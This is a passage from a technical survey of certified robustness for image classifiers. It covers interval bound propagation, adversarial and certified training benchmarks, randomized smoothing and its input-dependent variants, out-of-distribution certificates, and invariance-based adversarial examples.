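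CROWN shows how these jumps occur. Its lower limit on the output of a unit that may switch is the constant 0 if the input range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and the input itself otherwise. Suppose a unit has input x + w, where x lies between −1 and 1 and training adjusts w. The lower limit on the unit's output is 0 at w = 0 but −0.99 at w = 0.01. The true minimum is 0 in both cases, and the gradient at w = 0 does not reflect the drop.

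Sensitivity describes how the bounds change with the weights of the first layer. With IBP, the bounds are piecewise linear in these weights. With DeepZ, they can be ratios of high-degree polynomials, because λ is a ratio and every layer adds more ratios. For three weight layers with 100 units each, the formula allows degrees up to 60,000. Gradient descent can easily get stuck when optimising such bounds, although this worst-case figure doesn't show how irregular they are in practice.

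To isolate the effect of jumps, Jovanović and colleagues artificially loosened IBP. A continuous version widened every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU layer, and other versions widened them by a varying amount that could jump. With moderate widening, certified accuracy was 80.0% for the continuous version, 81.8% for the version with the fewest jumps, and 57.0% for the version with the most, although the bounds of this last version were strictly tighter than those of the continuous one. With very small widening, the number of jumps made no difference. Jumps can therefore harm training if they are large and frequent enough. No comparable experiment isolates the effect of sensitivity.

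*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) accepts both explanations and proposes smoothing the loss instead of giving up the tighter bounds. In the benchmark, IBP was still the most effective relaxation for training.

### When adversarial training gives more robust networks

*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) compares adversarial training with four certified methods: IBP, a faster variant called Fast-IBP, CROWN-IBP, and COAP, which uses the same relaxation as DeepZ. Since an adversarially trained network may be robust without a proof, the researchers attacked both kinds of network with an extended version of AutoAttack. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, with the same architecture for each data set.

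On CIFAR-10, the accuracies under attack were as follows.

| Norm and radius | Adversarial training | Best certified training |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 62.2% | 57.3% (COAP) |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 49.4% | 41.5% (Fast-IBP) |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 30.2% | about 32.5% (IBP variants) |
| ℓ2, 9/255 | 78.3% | 76.7% (COAP) |
| ℓ2, 36/255 | 70.2% | 55.3% (COAP) |
| ℓ2, 72/255 | 61.4% | 37.0% (COAP) |

Adversarial training gave the best result in every row except ℓ∞ at 8/255. Even there, the adversarially trained network classified about 76% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 46% for Fast-IBP. COAP, the tightest relaxation, was the best certified method in the Euclidean norm and at the smallest ℓ∞ radii, so the paradox does not hold in every setting.

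MNIST in the ℓ∞ norm was the other exception. At radius 0.3, Fast-IBP reached 94.2% accuracy under attack and adversarial training reached 90.5%. At radius 0.4, the figures were 89.6% and 67.9%.

Some of these exceptions may reflect weak adversarial training rather than an advantage of certified training. Two of them disappear in CTBENCH, which includes a stronger adversarial method, EDAC. On MNIST at radius 0.3, EDAC reached 95.02%, compared with 94.66% for the best certified network and 93.83% for ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, EDAC reached 42.48% and the best certified network 36.11%. CTBENCH has no results for MNIST at radius 0.4, where certified training had its largest lead.

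Not all provably robust networks show the large gap in the Euclidean norm, either. At 36/255, the attack in the previous section left the GloRo Net with 69.2% accuracy, close to the 70.2% for adversarial training here. The architectures and attacks differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the 15-point gap comes from these convex relaxations rather than from requiring a proof.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues examined three influences on the gap, partly with artificial data on two concentric spheres, one for each class:

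- With a larger radius, the gap between COAP and adversarial training grew.
- When the two spheres were closer together, the gap also grew, reaching about 35 percentage points under attack.
- When the attack could choose from more directions, it grew to as much as 45 points on the spheres, but only about 5 points on CIFAR-10.

They explain the third result by the shape of the set of allowed changes. When the set has more directions, one of them is likely to point more directly at the decision boundary. But each added direction also makes the set larger, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its shape from the effect of its size.

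All three changes also increased the number of units that could switch during training. This fits the geometry of a ReLU network, which has to approximate a curved boundary with flat pieces. If the ball reaches close to that boundary, more of the folds between the pieces fall inside the ball. The relaxations then become looser and training restricts the network more. De Bartolomeis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test this explanation directly, because nobody can change the number of switching units while keeping everything else the same.

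### Mixing attacks and bounds

The four methods in that comparison do not include the newer ones that combine attacks with IBP. These aim for a loss between the attack's underestimate and IBP's overestimate:

- SABR uses an attack to find a damaging point in the ball, then applies IBP to a small box around that point. In CTBENCH, the best setting for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 trained at a radius of 3/255, with a box one tenth as wide as the ball.
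- MTL-IBP adds the two losses, (1 − α) · attack loss + α · IBP loss. The best α was 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.
- TAPS applies IBP to the first layers and an attack to the rest. STAPS combines this with SABR's small box.

The mixed loss may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier computes them after training. The table shows the benchmark's results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The complete verifier, MN-BaB, had up to 1,000 seconds per image.

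| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified by IBP | Certified by MN-BaB | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 54.22% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 12.12% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 0.72% | 64.21% | 66.09% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

IBP can certify almost none of the test images for the MTL-IBP network, yet MN-BaB certifies more for it than for any other network. A small amount of IBP in training is apparently enough to make a network provable with stronger verifiers, without forcing its interval bounds to be tight. EDAC reached 72.42% accuracy under attack with the same architecture. Mixed training reduces the loss of robustness relative to EDAC from 16 percentage points with plain IBP to less than 5.

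At 8/255, mixing improves robustness much less. MTL-IBP certifies 35.41% of the images and plain IBP 35.28%, though MTL-IBP's accuracy on unaltered images is almost 6 percentage points higher. The networks with the lowest tightness had the highest certified accuracy at small radii, but there was no such clear relationship at large radii, and relaxing the restriction too much can make certification impossible.

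Recent progress has been modest. At 2/255, Melis and colleagues' student network has a certified accuracy only 0.67 points higher than that of the MTL-IBP network in the table. The benchmark's MTL-IBP networks averaged 64.00% across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

Comparing single networks can also be misleading, because each method can trade accuracy on unaltered images for certified accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* therefore compares the best combinations of the two accuracies that each method can reach. For most methods, an automated search over the training settings found better combinations than earlier publications had reported. The advantage of newer methods was smaller than claimed, especially at larger radii. SABR generally did best where accuracy on unaltered images was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy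 mattered more.

### What interval bounds allow in principle

Two theorems about IBP seem to contradict each other. Baader and colleagues, as cited by Jovanović and colleagues, proved that IBP-certifiable networks can approximate any continuous function as precisely as desired. But according to Mao and colleagues, Mirman and colleagues proved that IBP cannot precisely handle functions that are not invertible at some points. The absolute value function has such a point at 0, because x and −x have the same absolute value.

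A different network for |x| shows how both can be true. For x between −1 and 1, we can cap the sum of the two units at 1 without changing the function:

|x| = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)).

IBP now gives the exact range, 0 to 1, because the cap removes the impossible values. But if x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, IBP still gives 0 to 1, while the exact range is 0 to 0.5.

More units reduce this error. We can divide the height from 0 to 1 into N equal slices. For each slice, a small network computes how much of the slice lies below |x| and caps the result at 1/N. The results add up to |x|, and for any range of x between −1 and 1, the IBP bounds are wrong by at most 1/(2N). With 50 slices, the error is at most 0.01.

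No number of slices removes the error completely. If x lies between −a and a, with a smaller than 1/(2N), IBP returns the range 0 to 2a, twice the true width. The same happens with every ReLU network that computes |x| exactly, provided a is small enough. The output rises by a whether x moves left or right, and one can show layer by layer that IBP's upper limit is at least the sum of these two rises, 2a.

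The absolute error can therefore be arbitrarily small while the relative error near the turning point stays the same. Certification depends on the absolute error. If the margin stays above 0.02 throughout the ball and the computed bound on it is off by at most 0.01, IBP can prove that the prediction is safe. The network may have to be very large, and the theorem of Baader and colleagues shows only that it exists, not that training will find it.

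## Random smoothing and robustness that varies from input to input

Lipschitz limits and interval bounds restrict the network, but random smoothing works with any network because it replaces the network's prediction with a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. The smoothed classifier returns the class that wins the vote.

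Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard certificate. If the network assigns a noisy copy to the most frequent class with probability p1 and to the runner-up with probability p2, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2))

can change the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because a standard normal variable stays below 2.33 with a probability of 99%. With σ = 0.25, p1 = 0.99 and p2 = 0.01, the radius is 0.125 · (2.33 + 2.33) = 0.58.

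The proof is easiest to follow for two classes. Moving an image by a distance d moves the cloud of its noisy copies by d. In the worst case, the "dog" region contains only 1% of the original cloud but as much as possible of the shifted one. This region is a half-space whose flat boundary is at right angles to the shift and 2.33σ from the image. The vote changes only when the centre of the cloud reaches this boundary, at d = 2.33 · 0.25 = 0.58.

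Since a network with such a boundary could exist, no larger radius follows from p1 and p2 alone. Smoothing does not change a linear classifier, and the certificate equals the true distance to the boundary. Other smoothed classifiers may be more robust than their certificates guarantee. Smoothing also limits the slope, since Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, however steep the original network is.

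### What sampling costs

Nobody can compute p1 and p2 exactly for a neural network, so the guarantee is probabilistic in practice. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit on p1. They allowed a 0.1% chance that this limit is too high, so on average up to ten certificates in 10,000 could be wrong. For p2 they used 1 minus the lower limit on p1.

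Even a unanimous vote gives only a lower limit on p1, so the certified radius depends on the number of copies. If all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the lower limit is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. With 100 copies, the radius would be 1.5σ. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Prach and Lampert point out that a 1-Lipschitz network, by contrast, gives a deterministic guarantee without extra computation.

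Large radii therefore require a large σ, which lowers accuracy. The table shows the best σ that Cohen and colleagues found for each radius on ImageNet.

| Euclidean radius | σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Part of this loss comes from the shortcut for p2. If p1 is 0.4 and p2 is 0.2, the full formula gives a radius of 0.29σ, but the shortcut sets p2 to 0.6, so the program has to abstain. In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) separated abstentions from errors for the method of Cohen and colleagues. When σ rose from 0.12 to 1.00, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 47.2%. Abstentions accounted for 25 of the 34 percentage points lost, and misclassifications for 9.

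### Class regions that shrink

Smoothing can also erase a class region. Suppose a network labels a ball "cat" and everything around it "dog". Noisy copies of an input are most likely to land inside the ball when the input is at its centre. If fewer than half land inside even then, the smoothed classifier labels every input "dog".

In d dimensions, the noise has a length of about σ√d, because its squared length is the sum of d terms that average σ². For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.25, that is 0.25 · √3,072 = 13.9, and the length has a standard deviation of 0.18. A ball of radius 14.2 therefore contains about 97% of the noisy copies of its centre, but a ball of radius 13.5 contains only about 2%, so smoothing removes it. Without smoothing, the network would be robust at that centre up to a distance of 13.5, almost 100 times the common test radius of 0.141.

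Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) prove in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that every bounded region vanishes if σ is large enough. If a class region lies entirely within the range of possible pixel values, no point in it can have a certificate once σ reaches 0.708, whatever the dimension. For CIFAR-10, the calculation above gives a lower threshold of about 0.5, since no image is further than 27.7 from uniform grey.

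Regions that extend to infinity but narrow to a tip do not vanish, but their tips recede by a distance proportional to σ. For example, the points where two given coordinates are negative form a region with a right-angled corner. With σ = 0.25, a point equally far from both sides must be more than 0.14 from each to keep its class. If all 3,072 coordinates must be negative, this distance rises to 0.88, almost the full range of a pixel value.

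Real classes need not have such shapes. Smoothing doesn't shrink a half-space at all, and a region may be narrow in only a few directions. The noise has a total length of 13.9 but typically moves the image by only about 0.25 along any one direction. A region that is a ball in ten directions and unlimited in all the others therefore needs a radius of only about 0.8 to survive smoothing. Cohen and colleagues also trained their networks on noisy images, which encourages each class region to include noisy copies of its images.

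Mohapatra and colleagues could not observe the shapes of real class regions, so they measured accuracy class by class on CIFAR-10. For a network trained without noise, smoothing with σ = 0.5 left one class with 98% accuracy and more than three quarters of the classes with 0%. Training with noise helped considerably, but the classes still drifted apart:

| σ | Accuracy of the worst class | Accuracy of the best class | Mean certified radius, errors counted as 0 |
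|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 |

At σ = 0.25, training on ten noisy copies of each image instead of one raised accuracy on the worst class from 55% to 68%, but training on 50 lowered it to 48%. Mohapatra and colleagues suggest that noisy training enlarges compact classes, and that too much of it lets some of them dominate the others.

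These results are consistent with shrinking regions but don't prove that the regions are bounded. The collapse without noisy training shows only that the noise moves most images out of their own class's region. With noisy training, the network may do badly on cats simply because noise hides the details that distinguish them from dogs. The comparison also leaves out adversarially trained networks without smoothing, so it doesn't show whether their results vary less between classes.

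### Why the noise level cannot simply follow the image

The certified radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, so an image far from the decision boundary needs a large σ to get a large radius, while an image in a narrow region needs a small σ. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) found that the σ that gives the largest certified radius varies widely between CIFAR-10 test images. Several methods searched for the best σ at each test image and put it into the usual formula, but Súkeník and colleagues showed that the resulting certificates are invalid.

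The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies that have the same width. If σ depends on the image, moving the image can change the width too. Suppose a network answers "dog" within a distance of 13.4 of some CIFAR-10 image and "cat" everywhere else. With σ = 0.25, 99.5% of the noisy copies of that image fall outside this distance, so the vote is "cat" and the formula gives a radius of 0.64. At a neighbouring image, however close, the search might select σ = 0.235. The noise there has a length of about 13.0, so almost 99% of the copies fall within 13.4 of the original image and the vote is "dog".

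In this example, a 6% change in σ is enough because the length of the noise varies so little in high dimensions. Súkeník and colleagues prove that, without further knowledge of the network, no certificate for an image with noise level σ can include a neighbour with a lower level σ′ if

σ′/σ < √(1 − 2·√(−ln(1 − p1) / d)).

A slightly sharper version of this bound gives a minimum ratio of 0.908 for MNIST, 0.953 for CIFAR-10 and 0.994 for ImageNet when p1 = 0.999. Meeting these minimums is necessary but not sufficient, and the noise levels usually have to be even closer at larger distances.

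*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises the same objection to methods whose noise changes with the perturbation, because the certificate requires the same noise distribution for the original and perturbed images.

### Three repairs

Súkeník and colleagues let σ vary slowly, by a factor of at most exp(r·t) over a distance t, where r is a small constant. To certify a radius, their algorithm checks the highest and lowest σ that could occur at each distance. They use a larger σ for images further from their 20 nearest training images, assuming that isolated images tend to be further from the decision boundary. With r = 0.01, an image whose neighbours are 10 away instead of 5 receives only 5% more noise.

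Varying the noise by such small amounts has little effect. On CIFAR-10 with a base noise level of 0.25, accuracy on unaltered images was 78.0% with varying noise and 79.2% with constant noise, which was not a statistically significant difference. The spread of accuracy between classes hardly changed. The main benefit was that, for small σ, certified accuracy fell less abruptly near the largest certifiable radius. The method did better on artificial data whose geometry suited the rule for choosing σ, so a better measure of distance between images might help.

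Another repair keeps σ constant within separate regions and limits each certificate to a single region. Alfarra and colleagues adopted a version of this after recognising the flaw in their original method. Their program creates and stores the regions as test images arrive, so its predictions depend on the order of the images. Súkeník and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by choosing the order, and that restarting the program would change the classifier.

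Sun and colleagues avoid having to store regions by using two smoothed classifiers. The first chooses a noise level σ for each image from a fixed list, and the second classifies the image using that level. Each produces a certificate, and the smaller radius applies to the final prediction. If the choice of σ is stable within a distance of 0.6 and the predicted class within 0.9, the final certificate has a radius of 0.6. The two error probabilities add up, so each certificate may use half of the total error probability permitted.

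This method avoids the limit in high dimensions because σ stays constant throughout the certified ball, though it can change by any amount outside it. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 15.6% higher than that of earlier input-dependent methods at radius 0.5, 20.0% higher at 0.75 and 15.7% higher at 1.0. These are relative gains, so 20% would raise a certified accuracy of 40% to 48%. On ImageNet, the reported gains were 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Classification takes about 60% more computation than with ordinary smoothing.

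The method can still only give small certificates near places where the selected σ changes, even if the class is certain. The classifier that selects σ also uses a fixed noise level at least as high as the highest one on the list, so its own decision regions can shrink and it may miss small differences in the best σ.

### Radii fitted to the data

The robustness radius required in training raises a similar question for adversarial and certified training alike. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) illustrates the problem with two pairs of points, where the points in each pair belong to different classes. The points (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1) are 0.2 apart, while (1, 0.9) and (1, 2) are 1.1 apart.

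A single radius for all four points can be at most 0.1, because a larger one would create a conflict between the points on the left. A horizontal boundary at height 1 meets this requirement, but it passes within 0.1 of the point (1, 0.9), where a radius of 0.55 would be possible. Chowdhury and Urner also construct well-separated data for which a slightly too large radius makes the best robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs.

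CIFAR-10 seems to have the problem shown on the right. Yang and colleagues measured enough separation between images of different classes to allow more than three times the usual attack radius. The standard requirement therefore creates no conflict between those images, but it demands less robustness than many of them would allow.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, define an ideal classifier without a fixed robustness radius. It assigns every input that can occur its most probable class, and every other point the class of the nearest such input. An input's robustness region contains all points closer to it than to any input of another class. They prove that no classifier is more accurate, and that no equally accurate classifier has larger robustness regions everywhere. The regions need not be balls or even bounded. If the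 only inputs are a cat at 0 and a dog at 2 on a line, the cat's region contains every number below 1.

A classifier that takes a vote among the k nearest training points approaches this ideal as the number of training points n grows, provided that k grows faster than log n but more slowly than n. Ordinary accuracy requires only that k grow without limit and more slowly than n. Robustness needs the stronger condition because the vote must be correct throughout each region, and even one wrong patch would be an adversarial example. These results apply as n approaches infinity and do not cover neural networks.

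Chowdhury and Urner propose a version for finite training sets. They measure the distance from each training point to the nearest point of another class and draw a ball around it with a radius of at most half that distance. Balls of different classes never overlap, so random points from each ball can serve as extra training data with the label of the point at its centre. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained this way still approaches perfect accuracy if every input has one definite class. But the amount of data their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the dimension, and their experiments with a ReLU network used only synthetic data. Random points are also a much weaker test of robustness than an adversarial attack.

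*Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) fits the radius to the network instead. For each image, it uses the largest radius, up to a fixed maximum, at which interval bounds still prove the prediction. Binary search can find this radius because the computed bound on the margin never improves as the radius grows. However, a small radius may mean that the image is close to another class, or only that loose bounds make the current network hard to certify there.

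## Inputs far from the training data

All the certificates described so far concern small changes to an image. They don't depend on whether the image resembles the training data, so a network can give a certified label to a picture of something it was never trained to recognise. Closed decision regions would prevent this, because they end near the data and the network would reject every input outside them.

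### Certificates that grow with distance

Suppose a linear classifier separates daytime from night-time photographs of CIFAR-10 size by their average brightness m, which runs from 0 to 1. Its score is

f(x) = 55.4 · (m − 0.5),

and a positive score means "day". The factor 55.4 is the square root of 3,072, which makes the slope exactly 1, so the certified radius is |f(x)|. A photograph with an average brightness of 0.6 has a certified radius of 5.5. A blank white image has a radius of 27.7, five times as large, although it shows nothing at all.

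Limiting a network's slope doesn't prevent high scores far from the training data. If a 1-Lipschitz score is 0.3 at a training image, it can be as high as 10.3 at an input 10 away. With randomized smoothing, the certified radius is at most 3.8σ when 100,000 noisy copies are used. An input far from the training data can still get a certificate, but the radius can at most match that of the best real images.

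*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that the confidence of ReLU networks, and of piecewise linear networks in general, normally approaches 100% far from the data. Confidence here is the probability a network assigns to its predicted class. Such a network has finitely many linear pieces, so a straight line away from the data eventually stays within one piece. The scores then change at a constant rate, and the top score's lead over the others normally keeps growing. If the lead grows by 0.1 per unit of distance, it reaches 10 after 100 units, which for two classes means a confidence above 99.99%. A GloRo Net with MaxMin units is also piecewise linear, and because its Lipschitz bound is the same everywhere, its certified radii grow with the lead. Two CIFAR-10 images are at most 55.4 apart, but the blank white image shows that the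 problem can occur within that distance.

Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) prove in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* that if no layer is wider than the input, every connected part of every decision region is unbounded. The theorem covers ReLU and strictly monotonic activation functions. With two inputs, three hidden ReLU units are enough to create a bounded region. Each unit measures how far the input lies in one of three directions 120 degrees apart, and the output is 1 minus the sum of these measurements. This score is positive only inside a hexagon.

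Image classifiers often have layers wider than their input, and the theorem doesn't apply to these networks. For example, a convolutional layer with 32 channels at full CIFAR-10 resolution has 32,768 units for 3,072 inputs. But the usual training loss doesn't reward such a network for closing its regions.

### Certified digits in pictures of an anchor

Wang added three different noise patterns to a picture of an anchor and gave the results to a GloRo Net trained on MNIST. The network labelled them 4, 6 and 9, and certified all three labels. Wang thinks the images are probably just noise, and that the one labelled 9 looks more like a 0, if anything.

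The certificates are still correct, because they guarantee only that slightly different images would get the same labels. A GloRo Net can output "no certificate", but this rejects only inputs near a boundary between two classes. Wang makes the same point with a sketch of a cat-and-dog classifier, which may robustly label random noise or a wolf as a cat or a dog.

Wang chose the noise to produce this result, so the three images show that such errors are possible but not how common they are. He doesn't test an adversarially trained network on them. An ordinary one would also have to classify them as digits, because it has no way to reject an input.

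### Guarantees of low confidence

Other researchers have tried to prove that a network's confidence stays low on unfamiliar inputs. Radial basis function networks, whose units respond to the distance from a stored centre, assign almost equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained a similar guarantee for ReLU networks by using density estimates for familiar and unfamiliar inputs to compute the confidence. With ten digit classes, the confidence would approach 10% far from the training data. They also gave the first certificates that confidence stays low throughout a neighbourhood of an unfamiliar input.

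*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) trains the network to minimise a proven upper bound on its confidence around unfamiliar images. A digit classifier trained this way could tell letters from digits without having seen a letter. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines such guarantees in the ℓ∞ norm with high accuracy on familiar images. Its method also prevents confidence from growing as inputs move far from the data.

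These proofs limit the confidence in a label, but unlike the certificates of a GloRo Net, they don't guarantee that the label of a familiar image stays the same.

### Centroid Nets

Wang's own proposal, the Centroid Net, rejects inputs by their distances from learned class centres. An encoder network turns the image into a list of features, and training places one or more centres for each class in the space of these features. Let d₁ be the distance to the nearest centre and d₂ the distance to the nearest centre of any other class. The network predicts the class of the nearest centre if

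d₁ ≤ d₂ · (1 − η) / (1 + η),

and otherwise rejects the input. The threshold η runs from 0 (reject nothing) to 1 (reject everything).

If two centres lie on a line at 0 and 4, and η is 1/3, the network accepts an input only when the nearer centre is at most half as far away as the other. The first class then covers −4 to 1.33, and the second covers 2.67 to 8. The network rejects inputs between these regions as ambiguous, and inputs beyond −4 or 8 because, from far away, both centres are almost equally distant. η sets both the inner and outer limits, so a low threshold makes the regions very large. With η = 0.1, the first class would extend from −18 to 1.8.

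Wang also states a robustness guarantee that cannot be right. It is that if the encoder has Lipschitz constant K, and the closest centres of different classes are D apart, then two accepted inputs with different labels are more than (1 + η)·D/K apart. An encoder that leaves its input unchanged has K = 1, so the formula gives 5.33 for the example above, but the two regions are only 1.33 apart. The rejection rule and the triangle inequality give a bound of η·D/K, which is 1.33 here and approaches 0 as η does.

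The regions are also not necessarily closed in the space of images, although Wang says they are. A Lipschitz constant limits how far apart the encoder can place two images, but not how close together. If the encoder ignores some property of the image, the accepted region extends without limit in that direction, and the encoder could still place a picture of an anchor next to the centre for the digit 4.

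The only experiment uses Two Moons, an artificial dataset of points in the plane that form two interlocking half circles. Wang added noise to some of the test points. The GloRo Net rejected only stray points between the half circles, while the Centroid Net also rejected those far outside. But the Centroid Net's band of rejected inputs between the classes was thinner at its narrowest point. Wang presents the result as a proof of concept and leaves the rest to future work.

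In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) developed a similar classifier that compares an image's features with learned prototypes. They prove that if changing the features by less than ε can't alter the decision, and the encoder's local Lipschitz constant is L, then changing the image by less than ε/L can't alter it either. During training, they add Gaussian noise to the images and penalise the encoder if the features change too much. This tests only a sample of possible changes, so they describe the robustness as empirical. On MNIST, the network kept 52.9% accuracy under projected gradient descent at radius 0.20, while all networks without this constraint on the encoder essentially failed. But every input has a nearest prototype, however far it is from the training data, so this decision rule doesn't produce closed regions unless it can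 reject inputs.

### When people change the label and the network does not

A class region can also be too large near the data. If someone turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 with small changes, a network that still classifies it as a 3 is wrong because it is too stable. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues call such images invariance-based adversarial examples in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020).

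The researchers made the altered images from 100 random MNIST test images, without using any of the networks they wanted to test. For each test image, a program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other classes to find the closest match to it. The program then moved the test image towards this match, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand under the same kind of limit.

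Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. With a limit of 0.3, attacks succeeded for 21% of the automatic images and 26% of the handmade ones. With a limit of 0.4, they succeeded for 37% and 88%, respectively. People almost always agreed on the unaltered images.

The table shows how often each network gave the new label to the successful automatic images. Binary-ABS is another empirically robust network. The provably robust network has a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4.

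| Network | Limit 0.3 (21 images) | Limit 0.4 (37 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 0% | 8% |
| Provably robust | not reported | at most 11% |

The last figure follows from results that Tramèr and colleagues report for all 100 automatic images. The provably robust network gave the original label for 96 of them, so it can have agreed with people on at most 4 of the 37 images whose label people changed. It agreed with people on 63% of all the automatic images, about the same as a network that never changed its label would. On the handmade images, it agreed with people on 12%.

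All the robust networks did worse than the undefended one, and the provably robust network did not stand out among them. But if an image has a certificate at radius 0.4, the network's prediction is guaranteed not to change within that radius. If a change that small leads people to label the image differently, the network must be wrong on at least one of the two versions.

### The choice of radius

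One reply is that a radius of 0.4 is too large. Wang wants robustness only against changes too small to notice, since people may judge the image differently after larger ones. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) also explain in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that the limit on the size of changes was originally meant to keep them imperceptible. They defend robustness within such a limit as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, not as a complete definition of correct behaviour.

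The data support the reply for a radius of 0.4. The smallest distance Yang and colleagues found between MNIST classes, 0.737, is less than twice this radius, so the robustness requirement conflicts with the labels. A radius of 0.3 avoids this conflict, yet people still assigned a different label to about a quarter of the handmade images. A radius is therefore not safe just because the classes in the data are far enough apart. MNIST contains only centred, upright digits, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that even an infinitely large set of this kind might not include their altered images.

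On CIFAR-10, the usual radius of 8/255 is well below the 25/255 at which, according to earlier work, changes can reliably mislead people. But no single radius suits every change. In one example, a change of Euclidean length 19 to a photograph of a goldfinch replaces the bird with a pineapple, while a random change of the same length is imperceptible. A network that ignores every change of this size will fail to recognise the pineapple.

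A smaller radius may not solve the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained MNIST networks at radii from 0 to 0.4. The larger the radius, the less often the networks agreed with people on the altered images, and even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network. The robustness also did not carry over to larger changes. A network trained at 0.3 kept 92% accuracy under attack at that radius but only 7% at 0.4. They did not repeat this with provably robust networks, so it is unclear whether certified training at a small radius has the same side effect.

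Robust networks may rely on features that are too stable. For example, the number of bright pixels helps recognise an 8 in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4, but it doesn't define an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits made such features less useful and brought the networks closer to human judgement, though networks trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

A distance that matched human judgement would avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the classification task. With such a distance, one example per class would be enough to classify any input, because the nearest example would always have the correct label. They conclude that trying to achieve general robustness through robustness within a norm may be futile. Mangal and colleagues agree that nobody can formalise similarity of meaning, but they therefore keep robustness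 within a norm as a minimum requirement. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody treats a certificate as proof that the label is correct.

### Unseen classes and their nearest neighbours

A network that has to label an image from a class it has never seen might choose the class of the most similar training image. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues call this nearest category generalisation in *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories* (2020). They removed one class from the training data, showed the network images of that class, and counted how often it gave an image the label of its nearest training image, measured by Euclidean pixel distance.

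The table gives averages over ten held-out classes for MNIST and three for each of the other datasets. The radii are Euclidean. CIFAR-100 has 20 broad classes here, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 11% | 11% | 5% | 1% |
| Standard | 49% | 24% | 18% | 4% |
| Adversarial, radius 2 | 60% | 36% | 26% | 4% |
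| TRADES, radius 2 | 59% | 34% | 29% | 4% |
| TRADES, radius 4 | 59% | 37% | 29% | 5% |
| TRADES, radius 8 | 52% | 34% | 29% | 6% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, every robust network agreed with the nearest neighbour significantly more often than the standard network did, but the results varied widely between classes, and Yang and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. Robust training also lowered test accuracy, as it usually does. With aeroplanes held out of CIFAR-10, one TRADES network reached 52% agreement, compared with 36% for the standard network, but its test accuracy on the other nine classes was 66%, compared with the standard network's 90%.

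For 186 of 190 networks, fewer than 2% of the unseen images lay inside the regions that training had made robust, meaning that they were closer to their nearest training image than any adversarial example that attacks found. The class regions of robust networks therefore extend far in some directions and end nearby in others. Agreement was usually higher for images closer to the training data, except on MNIST.

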